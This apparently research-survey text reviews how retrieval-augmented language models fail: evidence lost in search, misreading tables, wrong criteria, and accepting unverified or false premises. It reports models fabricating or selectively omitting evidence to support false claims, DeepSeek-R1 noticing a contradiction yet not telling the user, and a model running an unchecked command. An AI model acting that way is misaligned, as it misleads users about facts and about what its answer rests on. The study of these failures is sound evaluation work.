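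Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, explain what a fixed corpus controls for. Web pages change or disappear, so the same question can become easier or harder between two tests. Commercial search services don't disclose how they rank pages and may change their methods at any time. Benchmark answers also leak onto the web, where an agent can find them directly. A fixed corpus lets researchers change only the search engine or only the model. On the fixed corpus, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with neural search. It scored 59.9% with Google's search service, but that score alone doesn't show how much was due to the model.

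This design makes the test somewhat less realistic. Every question in the set has complete evidence in the corpus, so the set doesn't test whether a model can recognize that an answer is missing. The corpus is also small. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with neural search fell from 10.36% to 7.11%.

Scores have since risen sharply. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, reached 94.94% with GPT-5.4 in November 2026, which is slightly above GPT-4.1's score with the evidence in hand. They also ran the same system on two larger collections:

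| Collection | Documents | Questions | Accuracy | Evidence documents found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 94.94% | 94.47% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 51.29% | 57.92% |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a web corpus | 553 million | 57 | 68.42% | 20.44% |

The original benchmark is close to saturated, but finding evidence in a large collection is still an unsolved problem. The rows use different questions, so collection size can't explain all of the differences between them. The 20.44% in the last row also makes the problem look worse than it is, because many ClimbMix documents repeat the same facts and a model needs only one copy of each.

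### Where the evidence drops out

**No search.** On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B was told to use the search tool but averaged only 0.94 searches per question with a neural retriever, so it must have answered some questions without searching. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of the open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy rose from 13% to 35%.

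**A poor query can miss the needed evidence.** In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) had eleven models answer 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, with up to five searches per question. They sorted bad queries into four kinds: vague ("learn more about HAT"), too broad, off-topic, and trying to cover several hops at once. "Date of coup in capital of DR Congo" would be an example of the last kind. A model can also pick up a similar but wrong term, such as "benzylic" for "phenoxyl", and keep searching for it. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs where this happened and 84.8% in the others. Hard questions probably cause both the wrong term and the wrong answer, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the query.

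A search engine can find the evidence but rank it too low for the model to see. Chen and colleagues also used each full question as a search query. Neural search placed 76.7% of the evidence documents in its top 1,000 results but only 14.5% in the top five, and the models saw only five results per search. Keyword search placed 13.7% in the top 1,000 and 1.2% in the top five. A model can find more of the evidence by searching for one clue at a time. GPT-5 eventually retrieved 62% of the evidence with keyword search and 79% with neural search.

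**A passage can be cut off or split badly.** To save money, the search tool in BrowseComp-Plus returned only the first 512 tokens of each document, while the average document has over 5,000 words. For 13.5% of questions, the answer didn't appear in the first 512 tokens of any document containing it. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%.

Shorter passages don't always help. Vuong and colleagues point out that a search engine needs surrounding text to recognise a good match, while the model needs short results because everything it reads stays in its context. Their system searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, returns only the best snippet from each, and lets the model request the text around it. A 30-billion-parameter research model reached 62.61% accuracy with plain neural search, 70.84% with a second ranking step and snippets, and 80.12%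 once it could also expand snippets and no longer received repeats. The second ranking step and the snippets were added together, so the first gain doesn't show that shorter results help by themselves.

This kind of loss is easy to mistake for bad reasoning. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the raw files of BrowseComp-Plus with command-line tools, which can find an exact string and show the lines around it. Its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 69.0% using neural search. Of the 176 questions it got right only with the command-line tools, neural search had found none of the key documents for 34, some for 83 and all of them for 59. Some of those 59 may be retrieval failures even though they look like reasoning failures, because a document counted as found if any snippet of it appeared, whether or not the snippet included the sentence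 that mattered.

Retrieval can also fail because the document collection is out of date. The Wikipedia collection that Vuong and colleagues used dates from 1 November 2023. Searching it for who holds an office today may return a clear but outdated answer, and the context would still pass a sufficiency test. These benchmarks can't show how often this happens, because neither their documents nor their reference answers are updated.

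**Stopping too early.** Astaraki and colleagues counted a run as overconfident if the model used fewer searches than the question had hops and still lacked evidence. On questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy was 61.5% in overconfident runs, 74.2% in runs that stopped at the right time, and 73.2% in runs that searched longer than necessary. However, more searching can make citations in long reports less accurate.

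GPT-5 stopped searching early more often than any other model. On 124 of the 390 multi-hop questions that it could answer from memory, it stopped after the one compulsory search with evidence still missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this. GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, so it probably stops early in response to questions that seem familiar rather than on all questions. An answer it gives after stopping early may well be right, but no retrieved document fully supports it.

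### When repeated search beats ideal evidence

An oracle condition is supposed to show the best result that retrieval could achieve. Astaraki and colleagues tested this assumption by giving each model the exact paragraphs from which the chemistry questions had been written, with no distractors. Even for four-hop questions, these paragraphs totaled only about 750 tokens. In a separate condition, the models searched for themselves, writing a partial answer after each search and using it to plan the next one.

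Average accuracy across the eleven models was 37.16% without documents, 69.14% with the ideal paragraphs and 80.89% with repeated search. All eleven scored higher with repeated search than with the ideal paragraphs.

Much of this advantage came from a difference in how the models answered. With the ideal paragraphs, GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens, so it gave a bare answer. With repeated search it wrote 449. The researchers therefore gave three models the ideal paragraphs again and told them to reason step by step:

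| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence with written reasoning | Repeated search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.32% | 78.08% | 81.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.13% | 81.45% | 84.49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.27% | 83.22% | 86.09% |

Written reasoning closed about four fifths of the gap, leaving repeated search ahead by 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the rest to the evidence arriving in stages, which lets a model concentrate on one hop at a time. They may be right, but repeated search also retrieved passages beyond the ideal ones, some of which may have helped. Giving the model the ideal paragraphs one hop at a time would separate the two explanations.

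Astaraki and colleagues also found that, after searching, models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large, or about 54 of 383 questions. They suggest that some models trust supplied text too much, or that an irrelevant early result leads to worse searches afterward. Some of these reversals may be chance, since a model that guessed right the first time could guess wrong the second time even without documents. An oracle condition that removes the distractors can't detect this kind of harm from retrieval.

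An oracle score is therefore better understood as a lower bound on what a model can do with complete evidence. It measures the model with only one prompt and one arrangement of the documents, so a real system can beat it. This also affects how researchers divide errors between retrieval and reasoning. GPT-4o got 43.7% of the questions wrong with the ideal paragraphs, and the substitution test would class all of those errors as reasoning failures. When it was also told to reason in writing, it got 21.9% wrong. Half of the apparent reasoning failures disappeared with the same evidence, so an oracle run needs at least the same instructions and room to reason as the system it is meant to diagnose.

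## Reasoning failures: the evidence is present and the conclusion is wrong

A model can have all the evidence it needs in its context and still give a wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did on BrowseComp-Plus. In the Kinshasa example, suppose the context holds document 2, document 4 and the document that gives 1960 as the year of independence. The model could still go wrong in at least six ways:

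- It reads the wrong value and writes "23 March 2004" instead of "28 March 2004".
- It misses a qualifier. If document 4 reports an attempted coup, for example, the answer drops "attempted".
- It fails to join two facts and answers that no document mentions a coup in the capital.
- It applies the wrong criterion. Asked how many coups the documents report, it includes a mutiny that the question's definition excludes.
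- It answers a different question, such as who led the coup.
- It miscalculates and puts the coup 34 years after independence instead of 44.

One wrong answer can fit several of these descriptions. A model that answers "1960" may have attached the wrong date to the coup, or it may have misread the question as being about independence.

### Is misreading a reasoning failure?

There is a good case that misreading a number in an image of a table isn't a reasoning failure. A model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 and reasons correctly from the 3 has made no error of inference. A text copy of the table would fix its answer, but better reasoning would not.

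Misreading still counts as a reasoning failure here, because the right digit was in the context and a better search wouldn't have changed the answer. But misreading and bad inference need different repairs, so it helps to separate them where possible, which the substitution test can do. If a correct transcription of the page corrects the answer, the model had probably misread it.

The convention classifies an error by what reached the model's context. If a program converting a scanned page to text turns an 8 into a 3, that is a retrieval failure, because the model never received the right digit. If the model has a 50-page document in its context and overlooks the page that matters, that is a reasoning failure, even though it looks like a bad search. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, gave models complete PDFs averaging 51 pages and scored how well they found the relevant pages,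 so what they call page localisation errors are reasoning failures under this convention.

### The right page and the wrong number

For *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 15,000 questions about charts, tables and mixed layouts in 5,859 PDFs and marked the pages that support each answer. Nine models each answered 1,452 of these questions from the marked pages alone, from three pages that a search component picked, and from the whole document. A model judge graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones. Without any document, no model scored above 21.4%, so memory contributed little.

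| Model | Marked pages only | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 fell 25.1 points short of a perfect score when it was given retrieved pages and 18.3 points short when it was given exactly the right pages. Perfect retrieval would therefore have closed only about a quarter of the gap. Some of the remaining 18.3 points may be due to grading errors, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 88.9% of a sample of answers.

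Sourati and colleagues then split the table and layout questions into 886 for which the search had found every marked page and 153 for which it had missed at least one. They compared each group's score with the score on the same questions when the models were given only the marked pages, so differences in difficulty between the groups can't explain the result. When the search found every page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra came within 1.9 to 4.2 points of their marked-page scores. When it missed a page, they fell 35 to 39 points short. Questions with a missing page were only 15% of the total, but they lowered these models' overall scores by roughly 5 to 6 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for all the other questions.

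The Gemini models lost accuracy even when they had all the evidence. When the three retrieved pages included every marked page, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower than it did on the marked pages alone, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but extracted the wrong value. Sourati and colleagues attribute the loss to distraction from the extra pages. This explanation is fairly well supported, because the prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions, and the loss disappeared on single-page chart documents, which had no extra pages to add.

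Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model Feng and colleagues tested, at 78.9%, even though it had to work from entire documents.

The annotators had also copied tables into spreadsheets, which allows a direct test for misreading. Adding the spreadsheets to the same marked pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5%, although the numbers were already on the page. Some of the gain may have come from the spreadsheets helping the model pick the right table on a crowded page, rather than from better reading.

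Misreading can also look like weak reasoning. With retrieved pages, the nine models scored 24.6 points lower on questions that compare table entries than on simple lookups. Misreading may explain part of this gap, because the spreadsheets helped most on the comparison questions, adding 17.4 points. A comparison requires several correct readings. If a model reads each cell correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads both cells in a two-cell comparison correctly 81% of the time, and all five cells in a five-cell comparison only 59% of the time.

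### Pages, regions and facts

Feng and colleagues divided the work into smaller steps. For each of their 1,124 questions, a model must give the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts in those regions, and the answer. In one experiment they gave four models the correct pages, then the correct regions as well, and finally the correct facts.

The facts raised accuracy the most for all four models, while the regions added little beyond the pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.5% in the main test. It gained 4.1 points from the pages and reached 92.0% once it also had the regions and facts, which together probably added about 17 points. Ministral3-8B, a much smaller model, reached only 78.6% with the facts. Feng and colleagues conclude that extracting facts is the main bottleneck.

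That conclusion is probably right for these models, but the experiment somewhat overstates the effect. A list of correct facts also shows the model which facts matter, and for a simple lookup the relevant fact is nearly the answer. The gain therefore reflects help with both reading the page and choosing which facts to use.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked large areas of a table as its evidence when it had the whole document in its context, and these areas happened to include the right row. When it was given only the correct page, it marked only one row, which was the wrong one.

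A benchmark that grades only the final answer will miss some of these mistakes. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with complete pages, regions and facts, and no other model did better. The true share is probably higher, because the judge credited a fact only if it came immediately before a citation in a fixed format.

### Answering a different question

Models also make mistakes when there is no chart or table to misread. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 639 questions from published reports of unusual medical cases that fall outside standard guidelines. Each question describes a patient's case up to a decision and asks for the next step. Claude 4 Opus changed details such as the patient's age, and added unrelated conditions, so that the patient differed from the one in the report. Only questions that physicians rated as realistic stayed in the set.

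With the source article in context, nine models answered between 76.1% and 89.8% of questions correctly. GPT-5.2 scored highest, compared with 56.0% when it answered from memory. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, a model judge classified more than 40% of the remaining errors as what Lee and colleagues call objective misalignment, where the model performs a different task from the one in the question.

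Some of these errors are debatable. One patient was bleeding into the chest from a damaged artery, and the reference answer was to arrange emergency angiography (imaging of the blood vessels). The model recommended angiography with embolisation, which also blocks the bleeding vessel. The judge marked this wrong because embolisation is a later decision. That seems harsh, since the question asked which intervention to pursue urgently and the model's answer included angiography.

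Other errors are clearer. In one case, doctors had already imaged a child's coronary artery from the inside. The article reports a CT scan of the arteries as the next step, but the model recommended imaging from the inside again. In another, a doctor needed to inflate a balloon to steady a catheter before advancing a wire, but the model left out the balloon. An AIDS patient with a worsening brain infection needed readmission to hospital, the drug pembrolizumab and repeat brain imaging, but the model recommended only the drug.

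Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may have more than one suitable next step. Physicians agreed with the judge's grade on 93 of 100 sampled answers. GPT-5.2 got about 10% of the questions wrong when given the article. That is not far above the 7% of sampled grades that physicians disagreed with, so the model's true error rate is hard to determine.

Feng and colleagues also found misunderstood questions when they manually reviewed nearly 200 errors. Among cases where the model had largely usable evidence but still gave a wrong final answer, it had misinterpreted the question in 30.3%. In another 27.3%, it had made a mistake in calculation or later reasoning, such as counting, removing duplicates or converting units. These percentages cover only one of four groups of errors, so they are based on a small number of cases.

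### Applying the wrong criterion

A model can find the right text, understand the question and still sort the text by the wrong rule. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 online discussions. The models had each discussion in full, at a median length of about 73,000 tokens, so no evidence was missing.

One question requires the model to count how many direct replies endorse, oppose or ignore a comment's proposal to crowdfund a billboard criticising a redesign of Apple's macOS. Of the ten replies, five endorse the idea, three push back and two change the subject. Some endorsements are jokes and one objection is a rhetorical question, so a model could find all ten replies and still get the counts wrong.

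Eighteen models averaged 43.9% with the full discussion and 55.0% when they also received the relevant part of the thread. Liu and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.7 in more detail on 510 questions. In some conditions, they also gave the model the correct label for each comment, such as whether a reply endorses the billboard.

| Help given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None, apart from an instruction to reason step by step | 63.1% |
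| Relevant part of the thread | 66.7% |
| Correct label for each comment | 81.4% |
| Both | 98.6% |

The separate gains are 3.6 and 18.3 points, but the joint gain is 35.5, so many questions needed both kinds of help. The labels add more than the location whichever comes first, so the order of repair doesn't change which problem looks larger, unlike in the worked example with retrieval and reasoning.

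The labels, though, supply judgments the model would otherwise have to make. Once every reply to the billboard comment has a label, the model only has to count. The 98.6% result therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.7 can combine correct judgments but has difficulty making them. When the model had to list and label the comments itself before combining them, its accuracy was only 70.0%.

A manual audit suggests the same. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors that Claude Opus 4.7 made when it had the relevant part of the thread. They attributed 60% to a misapplied criterion, 16% to the structure of the thread, 14% to counting rules and 10% to superficial cues such as matching words.

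Some of these criteria are open to dispute. Five graduate students new to the benchmark averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 questions, while the trained contributors who checked the draft questions chose the author's answer 91% of the time. Like the models in the ordinary test, neither group saw the author's written criterion. Given how often the students disagreed with the author, a model's "wrong" criterion may sometimes be a reasonable reading of an unclear question.

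### What handing over the evidence can and can't show

Giving a model the evidence directly shows which errors better search alone wouldn't fix. But this usually also removes irrelevant text, which makes the model's reasoning look better than it is in ordinary use.

On the marked pages alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. With retrieved pages, it was 13 points behind, even though its search component found more of the marked pages than GPT-6 Astra's did. A test with only the marked pages would have missed about half of this gap. A fairer test would add any missing marked pages to the retrieved ones and leave the distracting pages in place, so that the score reflects the model's reasoning in conditions closer to actual use.

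An oracle condition can also make reasoning look worse than it is. Astaraki and colleagues found that models given ideal paragraphs tended to answer too briefly. The supplied evidence may also be insufficient. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave small models passages that contained the correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without documents. But a passage qualified if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, so a passage about a football club in Kinshasa would qualify for a question about the capital of the DR Congo, even if it never mentions that Kinshasa is the capital. That context is insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, so some of these errors aren't reasoning failures.

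Pandey also graded strictly, requiring an exact match. Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the figure from 14.6% to about 21%. That is still low, but a result for a model this small is weak evidence about the much larger models in commercial products.

All of these tests also treat the supplied evidence as true, so they can't detect an answer that follows correctly from false evidence.

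## Good arguments from unverified premises

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Consider this example:

1. The Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile.
2. The Great Pyramid stands west of the Nile.
3. So the Nile runs between them.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is true. A reader who has never looked at a map of Giza has no obvious reason to object, and might set aside an hour to cross the river. But the Sphinx also stands on the west bank, a short walk from the pyramid, so the argument is unsound and its conclusion is false.

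A reader who checks only the inference will accept this argument, because the inference is correct. An entailment check has the same limit, since it treats the cited passage as true.

A valid argument does limit how likely its conclusion is to be false:

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + P(premise 2 false) + …

If a valid argument has two premises, each with a 5% chance of being false, its conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being false. With ten such premises, the limit rises to 50%. An unverified premise, one that nobody has checked against a source, has an unknown chance of being false, so the limit is of little use however good the reasoning is.

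If nothing in the context contradicts the false premise, the resulting error isn't a reasoning failure. It is a verification failure if the system could have looked up the premise and didn't.

### Where the premise comes from

An unverified premise can come from the user's question. "Why did the Egyptians build the Sphinx east of the Nile?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the Sphinx is east of the river, when it is actually west. Any direct answer, whether about religion or the quality of the stone, leaves that error uncorrected. The question "Is the Sphinx east of the Nile?" doesn't presuppose either location.

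A retrieved document, such as a guidebook that gives the wrong bank, can also supply the premise. The user may see only the conclusion and a citation, and never learn that the conclusion depends on that detail.

The model can also introduce the premise at an earlier step. While planning, it might recall "east bank" from parametric memory, put it in its notes, and treat it as settled when it writes the answer. These routes can combine. If a user mistakenly asks about the east bank, an agent can search for those words, find a page with the same mistake, and cite that page in its answer.

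### Usable and unusable premises

Suppose a passage about the Normans doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. If a user asks for the number, a model will probably answer that the passage doesn't give it. But if the user writes "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants" and asks for the total population, the model computes 4,800. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether models question a premise less when they can use it.

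The main experiment used school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. Madiraju added one unsupported premise to each problem. Some premises could be used in a calculation, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3", while others couldn't, such as "Given that Wendi was born in Ohio". Each premise was about either a person in the problem or someone not mentioned in it. Each of the four combinations had 150 items, and four models with up to 26 billion parameters answered all of them.

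A response counted as flagged if it stated that the supplied information wasn't enough to answer the question. It counted as committed if it gave an answer anyway, so a response that hedged and then answered could count as both. These are the results for premises about a person in the problem:

| Model | Flagged, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Committed, unusable premise | Committed, usable premise |
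| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

For both kinds of person, when a premise was usable, the models flagged it 8 to 30 percentage points less often than when it was unusable, and committed to an answer 9 to 37 percentage points more often. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in flagging was smaller for the larger model in each family, but it remained in every model.

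A program scored the responses by matching phrases. Madiraju read 40 of them and found that the first version of its matching rules had missed many committed answers, mostly to questions with usable premises. Correcting the rules made the effect larger. A sample of 40 is too small to rule out other scoring errors.

In one problem, Jones has 14 items, and the task is to find the total in dollars. With the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that "there is no financial information provided in the problem". With the premise that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The model could recognise that the price was missing, but it didn't mention this once it had a number to use.

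Models were also less likely to object when the question stated the missing fact instead of asking for it. On the arithmetic problems, flagging rates fell by 11 to 38 percentage points in the three models tested. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the result depends on one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, whose flagging rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the questions either way.

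### A wrong number in the model's own working

To test the effect of errors in the model's own reasoning, Madiraju took partly worked solutions and either deleted one intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one, then measured how often Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer.

| Position of the number | Correct after deletion | Correct after replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
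| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

Near the end of a solution, the model almost always filled a gap correctly, but it recovered from a wrong number only about a third of the time. It flagged the wrong numbers in 34% of cases. Unlike Jones's price, these numbers contradicted the problem, so the model could have found the errors by redoing a calculation.

Madiraju also had each of the four models read worked solutions and judge whether the answer followed. The models passed 78% to 99% of the solutions that lacked a required step. Passing these may be defensible, because a reader can often infer the missing step and the models weren't asked to check that every step was present.

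The results for invented facts are more relevant to unverified premises. The 26-billion-parameter judge rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact ones. So it could detect some invented facts, but it still passed about 71% of the solutions that contained one. It was more lenient towards gaps than towards invented facts, the opposite of what Madiraju had predicted. The smaller judges' results don't test the prediction well, and one of those judges returned "VALID" for 148 of 150 items.

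Having the model classify each question first is an obvious remedy, but it made performance worse in one test. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label every question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one small model, so a better prompt or a stronger model might do well.

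### When accepting a premise is reasonable

Madiraju raises a serious objection to the main experiment. Nobody told the models to reject premises in the question. A user who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" has supplied a price, and $42 is the correct answer at that price. People accept premises in ordinary conversation too, and Madiraju cites the philosopher David Lewis, who described in 1979 how listeners go along with what a speaker takes for granted. The premises were also only absent from the problem, not shown to be false, so Jones may well charge $3.

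This objection seems right for the main experiment. The results show which premises models tend to question, but they don't show that models fail a check when asked to make it.

The defence works best when the user is deliberately setting a condition, as in a "what if" question or a budget with assumed prices. It is weaker when the user believes the premise, as someone who asks why the Sphinx is on the east bank probably does. It is often unclear which kind of user is asking, but the model can state the condition in its answer. "At $3 each, the total would be $42" works for both, although the scoring would presumably treat it the same way as "$42" alone.

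Premises from documents and tools are different, because the user hasn't agreed to assume whatever a search returns. If the $3 comes from a web page and the model reports a total of $42, the user will take that as a claim about what Jones earned. The exception is when the user asks what follows from a particular document, as in "What total does this price list imply?" The answer is then conditional on the document's contents, so the model can accept them without endorsing them.

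A false attribution is still an error when the reasoning is conditional. On the SQuAD passages, models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before the invented premise. In an answer with citations, that wording would attribute the user's assumption to the source.

All the premises in the main experiment came from the question. Madiraju argues that the same tendency matters when premises come from retrieval, tools or other agents, but the experiment doesn't test this. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* provides some support, because instructions to abstain failed there once a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. A more direct test would put the $3 in a retrieved page, tell the model to verify every premise, and give it a second source to check.

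### Questions that presuppose something false

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested premises that are actually false. They collected about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge, and worded each one in five ways. For the Sphinx, the wordings were:

- **Neutral:** the user asks the model to verify whether it is east of the Nile.
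- **Mild:** the user has heard that it is and wants to know more.
- **Unequivocal:** the user calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- **Writing request:** the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
- **Writing demand:** the user tells the model to compile a comprehensive report confirming it.

A model judge labeled each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or taking no side. The table gives the share of false claims that models failed to challenge, either by agreeing or by taking no side. The models had reasoning turned on, meaning that they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering.

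| Model | Neutral | Unequivocal | Writing demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 25.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.0% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.1% | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 21.2% | 36.6% | 70.4% |

The study's main result is that the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, averaged over all five wordings. For writing demands alone, the range was 37% to 70%, but some users who demand a report may want a one-sided text, perhaps for a debate exercise. The unequivocal wording, for which the range was 24% to 37%, is closer to an ordinary question from someone who is mistaken.

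The models also failed to challenge 15% to 21% of false claims when the wording was neutral, presumably because they didn't know the facts or had them wrong. The difference between the columns is therefore a better measure of the presupposition's effect. Moving from the neutral question to the writing demand raised the failure rate by 16 points for GPT-5 Mini, 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 for gpt-oss-20B.

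Stronger wording made the models agree more with true claims as well. Qwen3 8B agreed with 57.5% of true claims when the question was neutral and 81.5% when the user demanded a report, while the share of false claims it challenged fell from 80.0% to 55.2%. Its overall accuracy only fell from 68.2% to 67.3%, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown the effect.

For the writing demands, turning reasoning on (or, for GPT-5 Mini, raising it from a minimal setting) reduced the share of unchallenged false claims by 4 to 19 percentage points, but too many still went unchallenged.

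Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 82% of those cases, it made small errors while assembling evidence, and later steps relied on those errors. In 43% of the failures, the model selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always in response to a request or demand for writing. A false premise in the question can therefore lead a model to add false premises of its own.

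A language model wrote most of the queries in that study, but the problem also occurs with questions from real people. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, 500 with a false presupposition and 500 without. The small models tested answered both kinds with equal fluency. When asked directly whether a question's premises were sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84, so it endorsed most of the false premises too.

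### Noticing a flaw and leaving it out

A model may also detect a bad premise and not tell the user. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 1,200 mathematics problems with deliberate flaws. Some contained contradictory statements, and others included a partial solution with a mistake. Fifteen models answered each problem twice, once as written and once with an instruction to check the premises for errors.

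| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported the flaw when told to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

A model's reasoning can identify a contradiction that its answer doesn't mention, as in DeepSeek-R1's response to a problem about yarn. The problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein, which is 91 yards, and that her grandmother used half. But it also says that Mariah used 182 yards. The model's reasoning returned to this contradiction several times, then discarded the fraction. It gave a combined total of 364 yards, whereas using the fraction would have given 273. A user who reads only the answer can't tell that it depends on one of two incompatible premises.

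Li and colleagues suggest that this also explains the low unprompted scores of o3-mini and o4-mini. It may, but a model that never looked for the flaw could also score 4%. To support the explanation, the model's reasoning has to show that it found the flaw.

The models were best at reporting direct contradictions and worst at reporting errors in a partial solution that they had to continue. Gemma-4-E2B's trouble with wrong intermediate numbers fits this pattern, although Madiraju's experiment used different models and problems.

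The large gains from an instruction to check are compatible with Madiraju's failed remedy, because the models in the benchmark were mostly much larger than Gemma-4-E2B and didn't have to assign a label before answering. The benchmark gave the checking instruction only with flawed problems, so it doesn't measure how often a model told to look for errors would object to a sound premise. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes general question answering worse, so such objections can be a real problem.

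### Results on newer models

Most of the models above are small or date from 2025, and newer ones do better on at least some tests. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how such a test works. The model gets a direct question about each false premise ("Does X exist?") and a question that presupposes it ("How is X usually applied?"), and it scores only if it rejects the premise both times. The test can therefore catch a model that rejects a premise when asked directly but accepts it when the question presupposes it. Opus 4.8 ranked first and Mythos 5 second, ahead of Mythos Preview, so both scored above 80% if the test was the same in both months.

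Other tests in the June document were less favourable to Mythos 5. Some prompts referred to something missing, such as a file the user hadn't attached. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing material in 82% of cases, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview and 91% for Opus 4.8. A model can check whether such material is present in its own context without searching.

In another test, the user quoted a teammate's subtly incorrect example of a software command, and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command and correct itself afterwards. That may be fine for a harmless command, but if the command deletes files, running it on a wrong premise can do damage before the model corrects itself.

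Mythos 5 did report a flawed premise in a data-analysis task, where existing code counted two people with no recorded age as zero years old. The model kept that method but told the user that the zeros lowered the average, and offered a fix. This is better than DeepSeek-R1's failure to mention the yarn, though Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user about the change.

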